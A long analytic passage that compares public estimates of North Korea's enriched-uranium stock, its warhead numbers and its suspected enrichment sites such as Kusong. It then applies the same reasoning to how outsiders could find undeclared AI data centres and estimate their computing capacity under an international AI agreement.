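The photographs do not show when Kangson started or how steadily any of the halls ran. If Kangson began only in 2018, after the truck traffic that had puzzled Albright, and every hall was productive 70 percent of the time, the stock at the end of 2025 would be about 1.3 tonnes before any deduction for reactor fuel. That is well below VERTIC's new minimum, and the photographs do not rule it out. VERTIC says that North Korea "could have produced up to" 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes. This range is better read as what the known halls could have made under one plausible history than as limits on the real stock.

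### Official and institutional figures

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes a more cautious range in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The appendix, by four researchers from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, lists North Korea's stock as "Uncertain" and puts it at 330 to 1,860 kilograms at the start of 2025. The researchers treat Yongbyon as the only known enrichment site and other plants as a possibility, which probably explains the low end, although the IAEA had named Kangson in November 2024. If another year's production raised the top of their range to about 2,050 kilograms, the range would overlap with only the lower third of VERTIC's.

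South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, told reporters on 25 September 2025 that the North held around 2,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. His source is unclear. One version of AFP's *North Korea could have up to 2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium* (2025) quotes him as attributing the figure to intelligence agencies. Another version from the same day quotes him as citing "experts including the Federation of American Scientists", an American research group. An intelligence estimate would be a valuable check on the public ones because governments have other sources, but if Chung was citing outside experts, he was only repeating the public estimates.

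| Estimate | Date of the stock | HEU, kg | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hecker, 2021 | End of 2020 | 600–950 | Capacity limited by the parts North Korea could get |
| Albright, 2023 | End of 2022 | 1,425–2,185 | At least one secret plant, running by 2010 |
| VERTIC, 2023 | End of 2023 | 280–2,100 | Many different scenarios |
| SIPRI yearbook, 2026 | Start of 2025 | 330–1,860 | Plants outside Yongbyon only possible |
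| Chung, 2025 | September 2025 | about 2,000 | Not given |
| VERTIC, 2025 | End of 2025 | 1,800–2,600 | One set of scenarios, with denser halls |

The estimates differ partly because they are for different dates. Five more years at Hecker's rate would raise his estimate to 1,475–1,825 kilograms by the end of 2025, just reaching VERTIC's range. Grant Christopher, one of VERTIC's analysts, put the stock at about 2,100 kilograms in June 2026, according to Straight Arrow News. Analysts who accept that there is a large, long-running plant outside Yongbyon thus tend to estimate about two tonnes, and all of them assume roughly 4 SWU per centrifuge.

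### From kilograms to warheads

The number of warheads depends on how much HEU goes into each. The IAEA's "significant quantity", its rough measure of one weapon, is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of 90 percent HEU. Two tonnes equals 72 significant quantities. AFP arrived at 47 bombs because it wrongly gave the IAEA's figure as 42 kilograms. Two tonnes would be enough for 80 warheads at Hecker's figure of 25 kilograms of HEU each, or 133 at the 15 kilograms that Albright uses as his lower limit.

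Not all the HEU is in warheads, so Albright subtracts 30 percent before calculating the number of weapons. This covers processing losses, scrap waiting for recovery, a reserve, and material moving between the enrichment plant and the bomb factory. It reduces his median of 1,770 kilograms to about 1,240, enough for 62 weapons at 20 kilograms each. Adding about 14 weapons from plutonium and subtracting six used in nuclear tests gives 70, close to the median of 72 that his software calculated for an arsenal of simple fission weapons.

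He considered that too high, because North Korea probably builds some larger designs. A thermonuclear weapon gets part of its energy from fusion and usually needs more HEU. A composite core contains both plutonium and HEU, so the small plutonium supply limits how many North Korea can make. When he averaged arsenals of different types, he got about 45 warheads, with a range of 35 to 65. Hecker had also given 45 as the most likely number two years earlier, but from less than half as much HEU, so similar warhead estimates can rest on very different uranium estimates.

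Laderman (2024), in *Fissile Material and Nuclear Force Structure in North Korea*, starts with how many warheads the country might want. The United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles. If it fired two at each incoming warhead, it could stop 22, so North Korea would need at least 23 to be confident of getting one through. Twenty more interceptors would raise that to 33. With a couple of weapons under repair, North Korea would need 25 to 35 thermonuclear warheads. For shorter ranges, Laderman assumes 10 to 25 warheads for each of eight delivery systems, as in India and Pakistan, or 80 to 200 in total.

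Using VERTIC's estimate for the end of 2023, Laderman calculated that North Korea might already have 21 to 23 thermonuclear warheads and could also have made 51 to 165 simpler ones. Laderman must have used the upper part of VERTIC's range, because 280 kilograms divided among even 72 warheads would be less than 4 kilograms each. Laderman concluded that the country might be close to having all the material it needed. North Korea began its second Yongbyon plant two months after the paper appeared. In June 2026, according to Davenport, Kim Jong Un announced updated numbers for the nuclear programme, which suggests a higher target.

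Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda estimate that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and has produced enough material for at least 90. The 90 includes the 60, though Straight Arrow News reported it as 90 more. Davenport reports that the Federation of American Scientists also gave about 60 in March 2026, but Kristensen and Korda produce both sets of figures, so the two are not independent. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026), updated in October, still cites outside experts for about 50 warheads and material for up to 90. The Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024) gave the same numbers.

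Changes in these figures do not necessarily track production. In *North Korean nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda estimated that North Korea had about 30 warheads in January 2023 and material for 50 to 70. A year later, they had raised this to about 50 warheads and material for up to 90. At 20 kilograms each, material for 20 more warheads would take 400 kilograms of HEU, about twice what the halls then running could make in a year. Some of the rise was probably because they had revised their judgement about material that already existed.

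At the high end, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean defence think tank, estimates 115 to 131 uranium warheads and 15 to 19 plutonium ones, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*. A stock of two tonnes would provide only 15 kilograms for each of 131 warheads, with nothing in reserve. A state may also choose not to turn all its material into weapons, a lesson Open Nuclear Network (2026) draws from the United States, where production exceeded military needs.

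### Why analysts expect more plants

The speed of the work at Yongbyon once suggested that North Korea had built an earlier plant elsewhere. If Kangson dates from 2003, as Lewis and Lair think, the engineers could have practised there, and the speed is no longer evidence of an undiscovered plant. In 2021 Hecker expected at least one plant outside Yongbyon and perhaps two, and Albright assumed the same in 2023. Kangson accounts for one, so by their estimates either one plant or none remains undiscovered.

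The surplus of centrifuge parts in the trade records is one reason to think there is an unconfirmed plant. Another is Hecker's view that Yongbyon quite likely produced LEU at 3.5 percent and sent it elsewhere, where other centrifuges enriched it to 20 percent, then 60 and finally 90. That would fit the LEU-type cascades in the state photographs. A 2016 Stanford report, which Kurbanbekov and colleagues summarise, proposed 4,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon and 2,000 at a secret "topping plant". That division is about right technically, since a little over a third of the enrichment work comes after the LEU stage. But the operators could also do this work in the known halls, as VERTIC noted.

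The early site that Heinonen inferred for the first Pakistani centrifuges could have closed long ago. If so, it would matter to inspectors reconstructing the programme's history but would add little to the stock of enriched uranium.

Officials' statements are a poor guide to the number of enrichment sites. In September 2025 Chung said that centrifuges were running at four sites, but six months later he named three. He may have been counting Yongbyon more than once, or he may have changed his mind. A claim about a real site can also be wrong in its details, as the American claim about Kangson's output apparently was.

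The public evidence is consistent with one more production plant but can be explained without one. If such a plant had run 2,000 centrifuges at full capacity since 2011, it would have added about 555 kilograms of enriched uranium by the end of 2025. A plant the size of Kangson's main hall would have added nearly 1,100 kilograms, more than half of a two-tonne stock. Errors about the known halls can make an estimate too high or too low, but leaving out an undiscovered plant can only make it too low.

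### Kusong

The most prominent candidate is Kusong, a city in the north-west. On 6 March 2026 Chung told a parliamentary committee that North Korea was enriching uranium to weapons grade at Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong. He cited Grossi's remarks to the IAEA board that month. But Reuters checked the transcript of Grossi's opening statement and found that he had named only Yongbyon and Kangson.

In mid-April the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reported that the United States had complained and intended to restrict some of the intelligence it shared about North Korea. Its sources said Chung's remark was the trigger, on top of wider American frustration over other disagreements. Park and Park (2026), in *Seoul denies classified info leak*, cite other reports that Washington had begun withholding some satellite intelligence about a week earlier. According to unnamed sources cited in The Korea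 Times' *US restricts intelligence-sharing with S. Korea on N. Korea's nuclear facilities*, the limits covered satellite information on the North's nuclear sites, including one in Kusong. The United States reportedly believed that Chung had used intelligence it had shared with Seoul.

The unification ministry replied that its minister had used public information. A spokesperson said that he had already mentioned Kusong at his confirmation hearing in July 2025, and that the ministry knew of no American protest or restrictions. The ministry acknowledged that the US embassy had asked about the remarks, but said it had explained them and understood that the embassy had accepted the explanation. The embassy gave Reuters no immediate comment, and South Korea's defence ministry would not confirm any change.

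Seoul's defence explains why Chung named Kusong, but it doesn't support his claim that a plant there is making weapons-grade uranium now. According to Park and Park, the ministry pointed to a 2016 report by the Institute for Science and International Security, which suggested that an early centrifuge research site might have stood near Panghyon Air Base in Kusong, about 45 kilometres west of Yongbyon, and could have housed up to 300 centrifuges. Either Chung overstated what the public sources supported, or he had information that wasn't in them.

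If the reports are accurate, the American reaction makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, but it is still weak evidence that Kusong has an enrichment plant. A government may object when an ally names any site it is watching, even one whose purpose it has not established. American analysts would have had reason to watch Kusong even if it contained no centrifuges, because the city has a machine-tool works where state media showed a flow-forming lathe in 2006. US officials have publicly discussed new enrichment plants elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service quotes the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency telling Congress in April 2026 about a "probable additional uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon". The research service's own summary of the enrichment sites does not include Kusong.

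Open imagery cannot currently settle the question. It shows an air base and industrial buildings, but a site like the one in the 2016 report would be far too small to recognise. By Habib's figures, 300 P-2 centrifuges need about 60 kilowatts of power and about 150 square metres of floor, which would fit in a corner of an ordinary workshop. Analysts have attributed all three sets of centrifuge photographs that North Korea has published since 2024 to Kangson or Yongbyon, so there is no interior picture to compare with a building in Kusong.

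A site of that size would also add little to the stock. At 4 SWU each, 300 centrifuges could produce less than 6 kilograms of HEU a year, or about 110 kilograms in twenty years. Kusong would add much to the total only if it had since grown into a production plant, and there is no public evidence that it has.

South Korea's military told The Korea Times that the restrictions had not immediately affected its intelligence gathering, and pointed to its coordination with the Americans during North Korea's missile launches in March and April. Monitoring a possible centrifuge site is different from tracking missile launches, because analysts may have to watch the site for years before they learn anything. South Korea is trying to acquire more reconnaissance satellites, but until it has them, a limit on American images would do the most harm to monitoring at places like Kusong, where commercial images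 are least informative.

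## Finding a hidden data centre from outside

An agreement to limit AI development would raise the same problem as Kusong, that of finding an unreported site that may look like its neighbours. Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months, so most proposals would control the chips and the buildings that house them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs. Each government would need some assurance that the other had declared all its large computing sites. If one refused inspections, the other would have to rely on the kinds of evidence that analysts use for North Korea.

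An undeclared data centre is a computing site that a state bound by an AI agreement has not reported. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader term "unauthorized data centers", which also covers known sites that exceed a limit on size or networking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden sites as a separate task, which includes finding large collections of chips spread over many places.

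### What verification researchers expect from outside observation

Wasil and colleagues list five methods a government could use without the other side's consent. Satellites could pick out specialised cooling units, the movement of computing equipment and heat from chips. Data from the electricity grid, obtained by espionage if necessary, could reveal a large unexplained load. Customs records might show more chips entering a region than its declared sites need, and banks could flag large purchases of hardware. Insiders could report a site if offered protection and perhaps a reward.

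They accept that a determined state could evade any one of these methods and recommend combining them. A LessWrong post, *AML for AI as a Verification Mechanism*, borrows the same idea from anti-money-laundering work. It proposes combining company registrations, split orders for servers, building permits, electricity use, job advertisements and satellite images. Many of its example sources are American public databases, and a state hiding a data centre would be unlikely to publish the equivalent.

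Baker and colleagues expect less from satellites, classing satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their six main layers of verification. Three of those layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise recommends using imagery alongside other methods.

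North Korea's record supports this ranking. Open-source analysts found Kangson only with help from a defector and American intelligence, and the government itself revealed the first Yongbyon plant. But satellites appear more often in proposals for controlling AI hardware. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), six include satellite surveillance, five include protection for whistleblowers, and four include human intelligence or interviews.

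### A data centre compared with a centrifuge plant

Large data centres use far more power than centrifuge plants. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, named after a 2022 Nvidia chip, and allow about one kilowatt for each. Nearly all of that power becomes heat. The table compares their figures, extended to 100,000 chips, with North Korean sites that give off similar amounts of heat.

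| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | North Korean comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large groups of cooling towers or chillers | Light-water reactor at full power, 100 MW of heat |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Older reactor's waste heat, about 12 MW |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | Kangson's main hall, about 0.8 MW |
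| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 300 centrifuges, as suggested for Kusong, 0.06 MW |

A site with 100,000 chips therefore gives off more than a hundred times as much heat as Kangson's main hall and uses over twenty times as much power as all the centrifuges in VERTIC's national count. By these measures, the largest data centres resemble reactors, which outsiders have monitored fairly well, while a site with 1,000 chips is about as hard to find as Kangson.

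Data centres and enrichment plants are hard to tell apart by floor space. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres, slightly less than Kangson's main hall. But the data centre gives off much more heat, about 5,000 watts per square metre compared with 350 at Kangson. Gaseous-diffusion plants used about 10,000. Like those plants, data centres are the kind of hot industrial building that Zhang and von Hippel hoped to monitor with Landsat.

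Cooling may limit the value of infrared imaging, which Wasil and colleagues call "particularly promising" for concealed data centres because the heat from chips is hard to mask. A data centre's cooling system carries the heat away from the hall, and cooling towers get rid of most of it by evaporating water, so a thermal satellite may record only a modest rise in surface temperature at a site releasing 100 megawatts. The site's size still makes detection easier. At the same density, 100,000 chips would cover about 20,000 square metres, or two Landsat pixels, while Kangson's main hall fills less than a quarter of one. On cold days, an ordinary satellite image might also show vapour above the towers.

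The cooling equipment is a better sign than the temperature. Epoch AI, a research institute that maps the largest AI data centres, looks for it in satellite images. TechSpot reports that modern sites produce so much heat that the equipment usually extends around the outside of the buildings or across their roofs. Koopmanschap and Barten use a survey of American commercial buildings to show why such equipment stands out. Cooling towers serve 43 percent of buildings larger than 18,500 square metres, but only 3 percent of smaller ones. A large group of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre hall would be unusual.

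At Kangson and Yongbyon, analysts drew the wrong conclusion when they could not find cooling units. The absence of such units would be stronger evidence against a 100-megawatt data centre, because that much heat requires a lot of cooling equipment. Wasil and colleagues mention that the heat could be pumped into a large body of water, but the warm outflow could then be detected, as it is at Yongbyon's reactors.

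A large data centre's power supply is also harder to hide than an enrichment plant's. Albright thought the lines to Kangson looked too small for a large enrichment plant, but a one-megawatt supply is easy to overlook or bury. A 100-megawatt data centre needs a substantial grid connection or its own power station, though the generators may be some distance away. TechSpot reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, powered a data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers spotted the turbines and batteries in satellite images, and also had Musk's public statements about the number of chips.

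A data centre may be harder to monitor than an enrichment plant only in its deliveries. An enrichment plant needs uranium for as long as it runs, whereas a data centre receives most of its hardware during fitting-out. With eight chips to a server, 100,000 chips would mean 12,500 servers, which could arrive in ordinary lorries over several months. After that the site needs mainly electricity, perhaps water, and occasional spare parts, and its output leaves by cable. Analysts would lose little from the lack of regular deliveries, since they have never reported seeing a UF6 cylinder move at Yongbyon.

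### Smaller sites in larger countries

Satellite detection seems to work for data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the evidence for that limit is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten base the limit on a classifier by Joshua Clymer, a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

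Recognising known data centres is also easier than searching a country for unknown ones, because a search produces false alarms. If analysts had 100,000 candidate buildings and the program wrongly flagged one percent of them, they would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate. Looking for cooling towers would narrow the list less than the survey percentages suggest. The United States has almost six million commercial buildings, so the 3 percent of smaller ones with cooling towers still amounts to more than 150,000. Most of these have smaller rooftop towers than a 10-megawatt data centre would need, but the survey leaves out factories, many of which have large cooling systems.

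A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and factories that run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That averages 75 megawatts each, enough to power 75,000 H100-equivalents. A mine is also a building full of computers with cooling equipment outside, so it would be hard to tell from an AI site by its power use or appearance.

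There are also many legitimate data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000. Inspectors could plausibly check every site above 10 megawatts, but checking every site above 0.1 megawatts would be a much larger task, even before they looked at buildings not labelled as data centres.

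A hidden data centre would also be harder to find in China than in North Korea, because China covers about eighty times the area and has far more industry. A 100-megawatt site running all year would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours of electricity, less than 0.01 percent of China's consumption. An investigator could not detect that in national statistics and would need records from the local grid or a reason to look at a particular place.

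A state might also divide the work among several sites. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method that cut the bandwidth needed between distant sites by a factor of 100, which reduces the need for a single very large data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. Twenty such groups would hold 100,000 chips, but each group would draw only about 5 megawatts, which is in the range missing from Clymer's sample.

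Using more sites also creates more chances of discovery. If investigators had a 10 percent chance of finding each of twenty sites, and the chances were independent, they would find at least one with a probability of:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent

The chances of finding each site would probably not be independent, though. A satellite method that cannot identify one 5-megawatt site is likely to miss all twenty for the same reason. The extra sites would do more to increase the chance of detection through informants and purchase records, because every site needs staff, equipment and a network connection.

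The largest successful decentralised training run so far was about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. This is good evidence against a secret project that relies on huge numbers of ordinary computers, but weaker evidence against a government project that uses a few well-connected sites full of AI chips, which would be much easier to engineer.

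How useful satellites would be depends on where an agreement sets its limits. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would prohibit computing sites above roughly 100,000 H100 chips and another above roughly 10,000, assuming each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Satellites have a reasonable chance of finding sites that large. But both proposals would also require licences for sites a hundred times smaller, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would monitor groups of as few as 16 chips. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, roughly a quarter of the power that 300 centrifuges would need at Kusong.

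The limits would also have to fall over time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, while better chips fit the same computing into a smaller building. Satellites might therefore miss a future site that is as capable as one they can find today.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Because small sites are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory and searching for secret data centres only as a supplement. The chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate, and very few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The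 United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), whose recommendations do not represent the UN's position, also argues that this concentration would make verification easier because fewer parties would need to consent.

North Korea's purchases show how this approach can work and how it can fail. Orders for aluminium tubes alerted the CIA to a centrifuge plant about five years before American intelligence reportedly noticed Kangson, but purchase records overstated the number of centrifuges in its main hall by a factor of two or three. The records became even less useful once North Korea could probably make its own rotors.

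Advanced chips are much harder to make in secret than centrifuge rotors. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for leading AI chips infeasible today and expect it to remain so for some years. But customs records would miss chips that a country makes openly at home, and China has its own chip designers and factories. An agreement would therefore need inspectors at chip factories in China as well as in other countries.

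Chips already in use are a more immediate difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten report Epoch AI figures covering 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Public records link 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to a particular company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

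Epoch had matched only about 15 percent of the chips to particular sites, even where it knew who owned them. It was looking only for large sites, and it told 404 Media in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. Most of the owners had no reason to hide from Epoch, so the low figure shows how much an outside search can miss even without concealment.

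Epoch AI's method also depends on open records. Its *Data Centers* lists satellite imagery and building permits among its sources. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that candidate sites came from public sources and earlier research, and were then confirmed with permits, company documents and images. The images therefore served mainly to check locations already identified, as at Kangson. A state hiding a data centre would try to remove the documents that lead researchers to candidate sites.

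### How long discovery might take

The two best-known North Korean cases show how much it helps to know where to look. The second Yongbyon plant, built in a complex that analysts had watched for decades, became public six months after its first foundation holes appeared. Kangson became public about 17 years after construction began. These times can't be applied directly to data centres.

The delay at Kangson was shorter than 17 years for governments, since US intelligence reportedly noticed the site after six years and suspected a nuclear role after nine. Commercial satellites photographed the area much less often in 2001 than they would now. Daily images would probably shorten the delay, but they did not prevent the six-month gap at Yongbyon.

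Large data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). If outsiders noticed one as quickly as they noticed the second Yongbyon plant, they would have at least several months to respond before it opened. If they took six years, as American intelligence did at Kangson, the site might already have been running for two to five years. Its owners would probably have replaced many of the chips by then.

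The original Yongbyon plant is a better precedent for computing hidden within ordinary industry. North Korea built it inside an existing workshop, and analysts watching the complex did not realise what it was. Converting an existing factory into a data centre would also avoid the open foundations and bare frame that analysts rely on. A large site would still need new cooling and power equipment outdoors, giving analysts a clue they did not have in 2010. A one-megawatt site might need little beyond what the building already had.

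Finding a hidden data centre late would do a different kind of damage from finding an enrichment plant late. At Lair's estimated capacity, Kangson's main hall could make enough HEU for one bomb in about four months, taking Hecker's figure of 25 kilograms per bomb. Inspectors who arrived years later could still try to account for the uranium. A training run can also finish within months, but its owners can then copy the model to other computers, so finding the data centre would no longer be enough to control the model.

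### How much could stay hidden

The most optimistic published estimate comes from *Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that each side can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the forecasters believe the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres that would be hard to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest.

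This is much higher than the 15 percent that Epoch has located, but Epoch works from public information, while in *Plan A* two powerful governments open company records and send inspectors. The higher figure is a forecast of how well such a search would go, and no government has yet attempted one. The blog's author also wrote some of *Plan A*, so his support for the estimate is not independent.

The number of chips in the missing 1.5 percent depends on the total used. For Epoch's worldwide total, it is about 300,000 chips, enough for three sites of 100,000. Astral Codex Ten also applies the percentage to China's chips alone. If China had only the 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to it, the hidden share would be about 17,000 chips, drawing around 17 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of roughly a million unaccounted-for chips is higher than either, and they use it as an approximate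 upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is very loose, because a single site of that size would need about 1,000 megawatts and the missing chips probably have many owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that outsiders could not confidently rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000. Satellites alone might therefore miss all of the smaller Chinese remainder in *Plan A*, if its owners kept it in one place and took care to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the probability of finding a hidden site or how long it would take.

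Optimists reply that an agreement can tolerate some hidden chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the group also thinks that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. On this view, verification only has to keep secret projects small enough that the inspected ones stay ahead. The time estimate is the weak point, because faster progress in algorithms would let the same hidden chips do more.

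Others are optimistic because of what inspectors could do inside known sites. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes would install special verification hardware and use a jointly checked data centre to test claims without exposing secrets. This would help a great deal to prevent cheating at declared sites, but governments would still need another way to find undeclared ones.

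The history of nuclear inspections gives both sides some support. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that an older inspection system, designed mainly for declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. A stronger version, which gives inspectors more access to suspect sites, has had no known major failures. This record is encouraging, but it would not include a secret site that nobody has discovered. Inspectors in both systems depended on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared facilities.

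North Korea has never accepted the stronger system. Its record is therefore a guide to what outsiders can find when a state refuses all access, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume at least some participation from the countries under an AI agreement. With access, satellite analysts would only have to produce a list of sites short enough for inspectors to visit, without proving what each building contained. Analysts argued about Kangson from outside for six years, whereas American suspicions about the tunnels at Kumchang-ni ended after inspectors went in.

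## Estimating what a data centre holds and does

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips and ask what they were running. If a government keeps inspectors out, outsiders have to estimate both from what stands around the building. For a large site, they can usually estimate the computing capacity to within a factor of about two. They have much less evidence of what the chips are doing, which many proposed AI rules depend on.

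### From cooling fans to computing capacity

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates. Its database covers 99 AI data centres, mostly in the United States. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The database has grown quickly since July, when Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of chips to sites.

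Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the cooling equipment. In images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units, and count and measure the fans. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how much heat a unit of each kind can remove. From there, the calculation is:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

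IT power is the electricity available to the computers and their network. The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. To get the peak power of the whole site, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The next step gives the number of chips:

Chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × allowance for the rest of the server and network)

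Satellite images do not show which chips a data centre holds. When the owner has not disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the company was buying about three months before the building opened. It then multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed and expresses the result in H100-equivalents.

The calculation for a centrifuge hall works the same way, from floor space to number of machines to yearly output. But the output of each centrifuge is much less certain than the speed of a chip, which Nvidia publishes in its data sheets.

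### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI's cooling formula has performed well where it could be checked. An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the formula gives a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute through the towers, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

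Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the operators run the equipment. In practice, Epoch AI's estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figures it could find. It expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These results probably make the method look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted its formulas to fit the same reference figures, some of which were also estimates.

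Power connections provide a separate check. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI calculated a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, against a published figure of 300. The local utility had disclosed that one substation would supply 150 megawatts. A newer substation looked about the same size, which suggested another 150, and the utility's announcement matched that estimate. Epoch AI had six estimates for each building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, based on different kinds of evidence. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

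Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a power use of 1,500 megawatts. It noticed the mistake because a building of that size could not plausibly use so much power, but it might have missed a twofold error. Conversely, analysts could underestimate Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious cooling fans outside yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

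### Huawei's campus at Horinger

A Chinese site is a better guide to how the method would work under an agreement, because analysts have fewer permits and company documents with which to correct their mistakes. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and found four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

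Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies this capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. That leaves about 216 megawatts, including 170 in the three buildings that seemed to be operating by August 2026. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales over time to infer that these three held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Their figures work out at roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and network:

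170,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts per chip = about 113,000 chips

According to Huawei's disclosures, a 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100. The three buildings therefore hold the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The top of that interval is nearly four times the bottom, a wider range than the twofold gap in centrifuge counts at the second Yongbyon plant. The occupancy figure is one weak point, since it describes the whole zone rather than Huawei's buildings. If every rack were full, the central estimate would rise to about 107,000. Koopmanschap and Barten's allowance of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent would give 170,000, which is above the interval because the allowance does not account for the extra power Huawei's chips need to do the same work.

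Cottier and Bye also checked their estimate against Huawei's total sales and found that Horinger would have used 11 percent of all the 910C chips sold by March 2026, which is plausible. This check would have exposed a very large overestimate, but it could not reveal an error of a factor of two.

The evidence that the buildings are running is fairly good. In one image, the cooling-tower fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades moved in between. Another image shows what looks like vapour above at least one tower. Working cooling is a better sign of operation here than at Yongbyon because most of it removes heat from the computers, but moving fans do not show how many racks are full. When Epoch AI judged a second building operational in May 2026, it raised the site's IT power from 42 to 87 megawatts in a single step.

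### New chips and hours in use

A new generation of chips can raise a data centre's output, as a better rotor raises a centrifuge's. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds, while computing capacity would grow to about four and a half times its present level. Outsiders would see the additional cooling equipment, but they would have to know about the new chips to tell how much computing capacity had grown.

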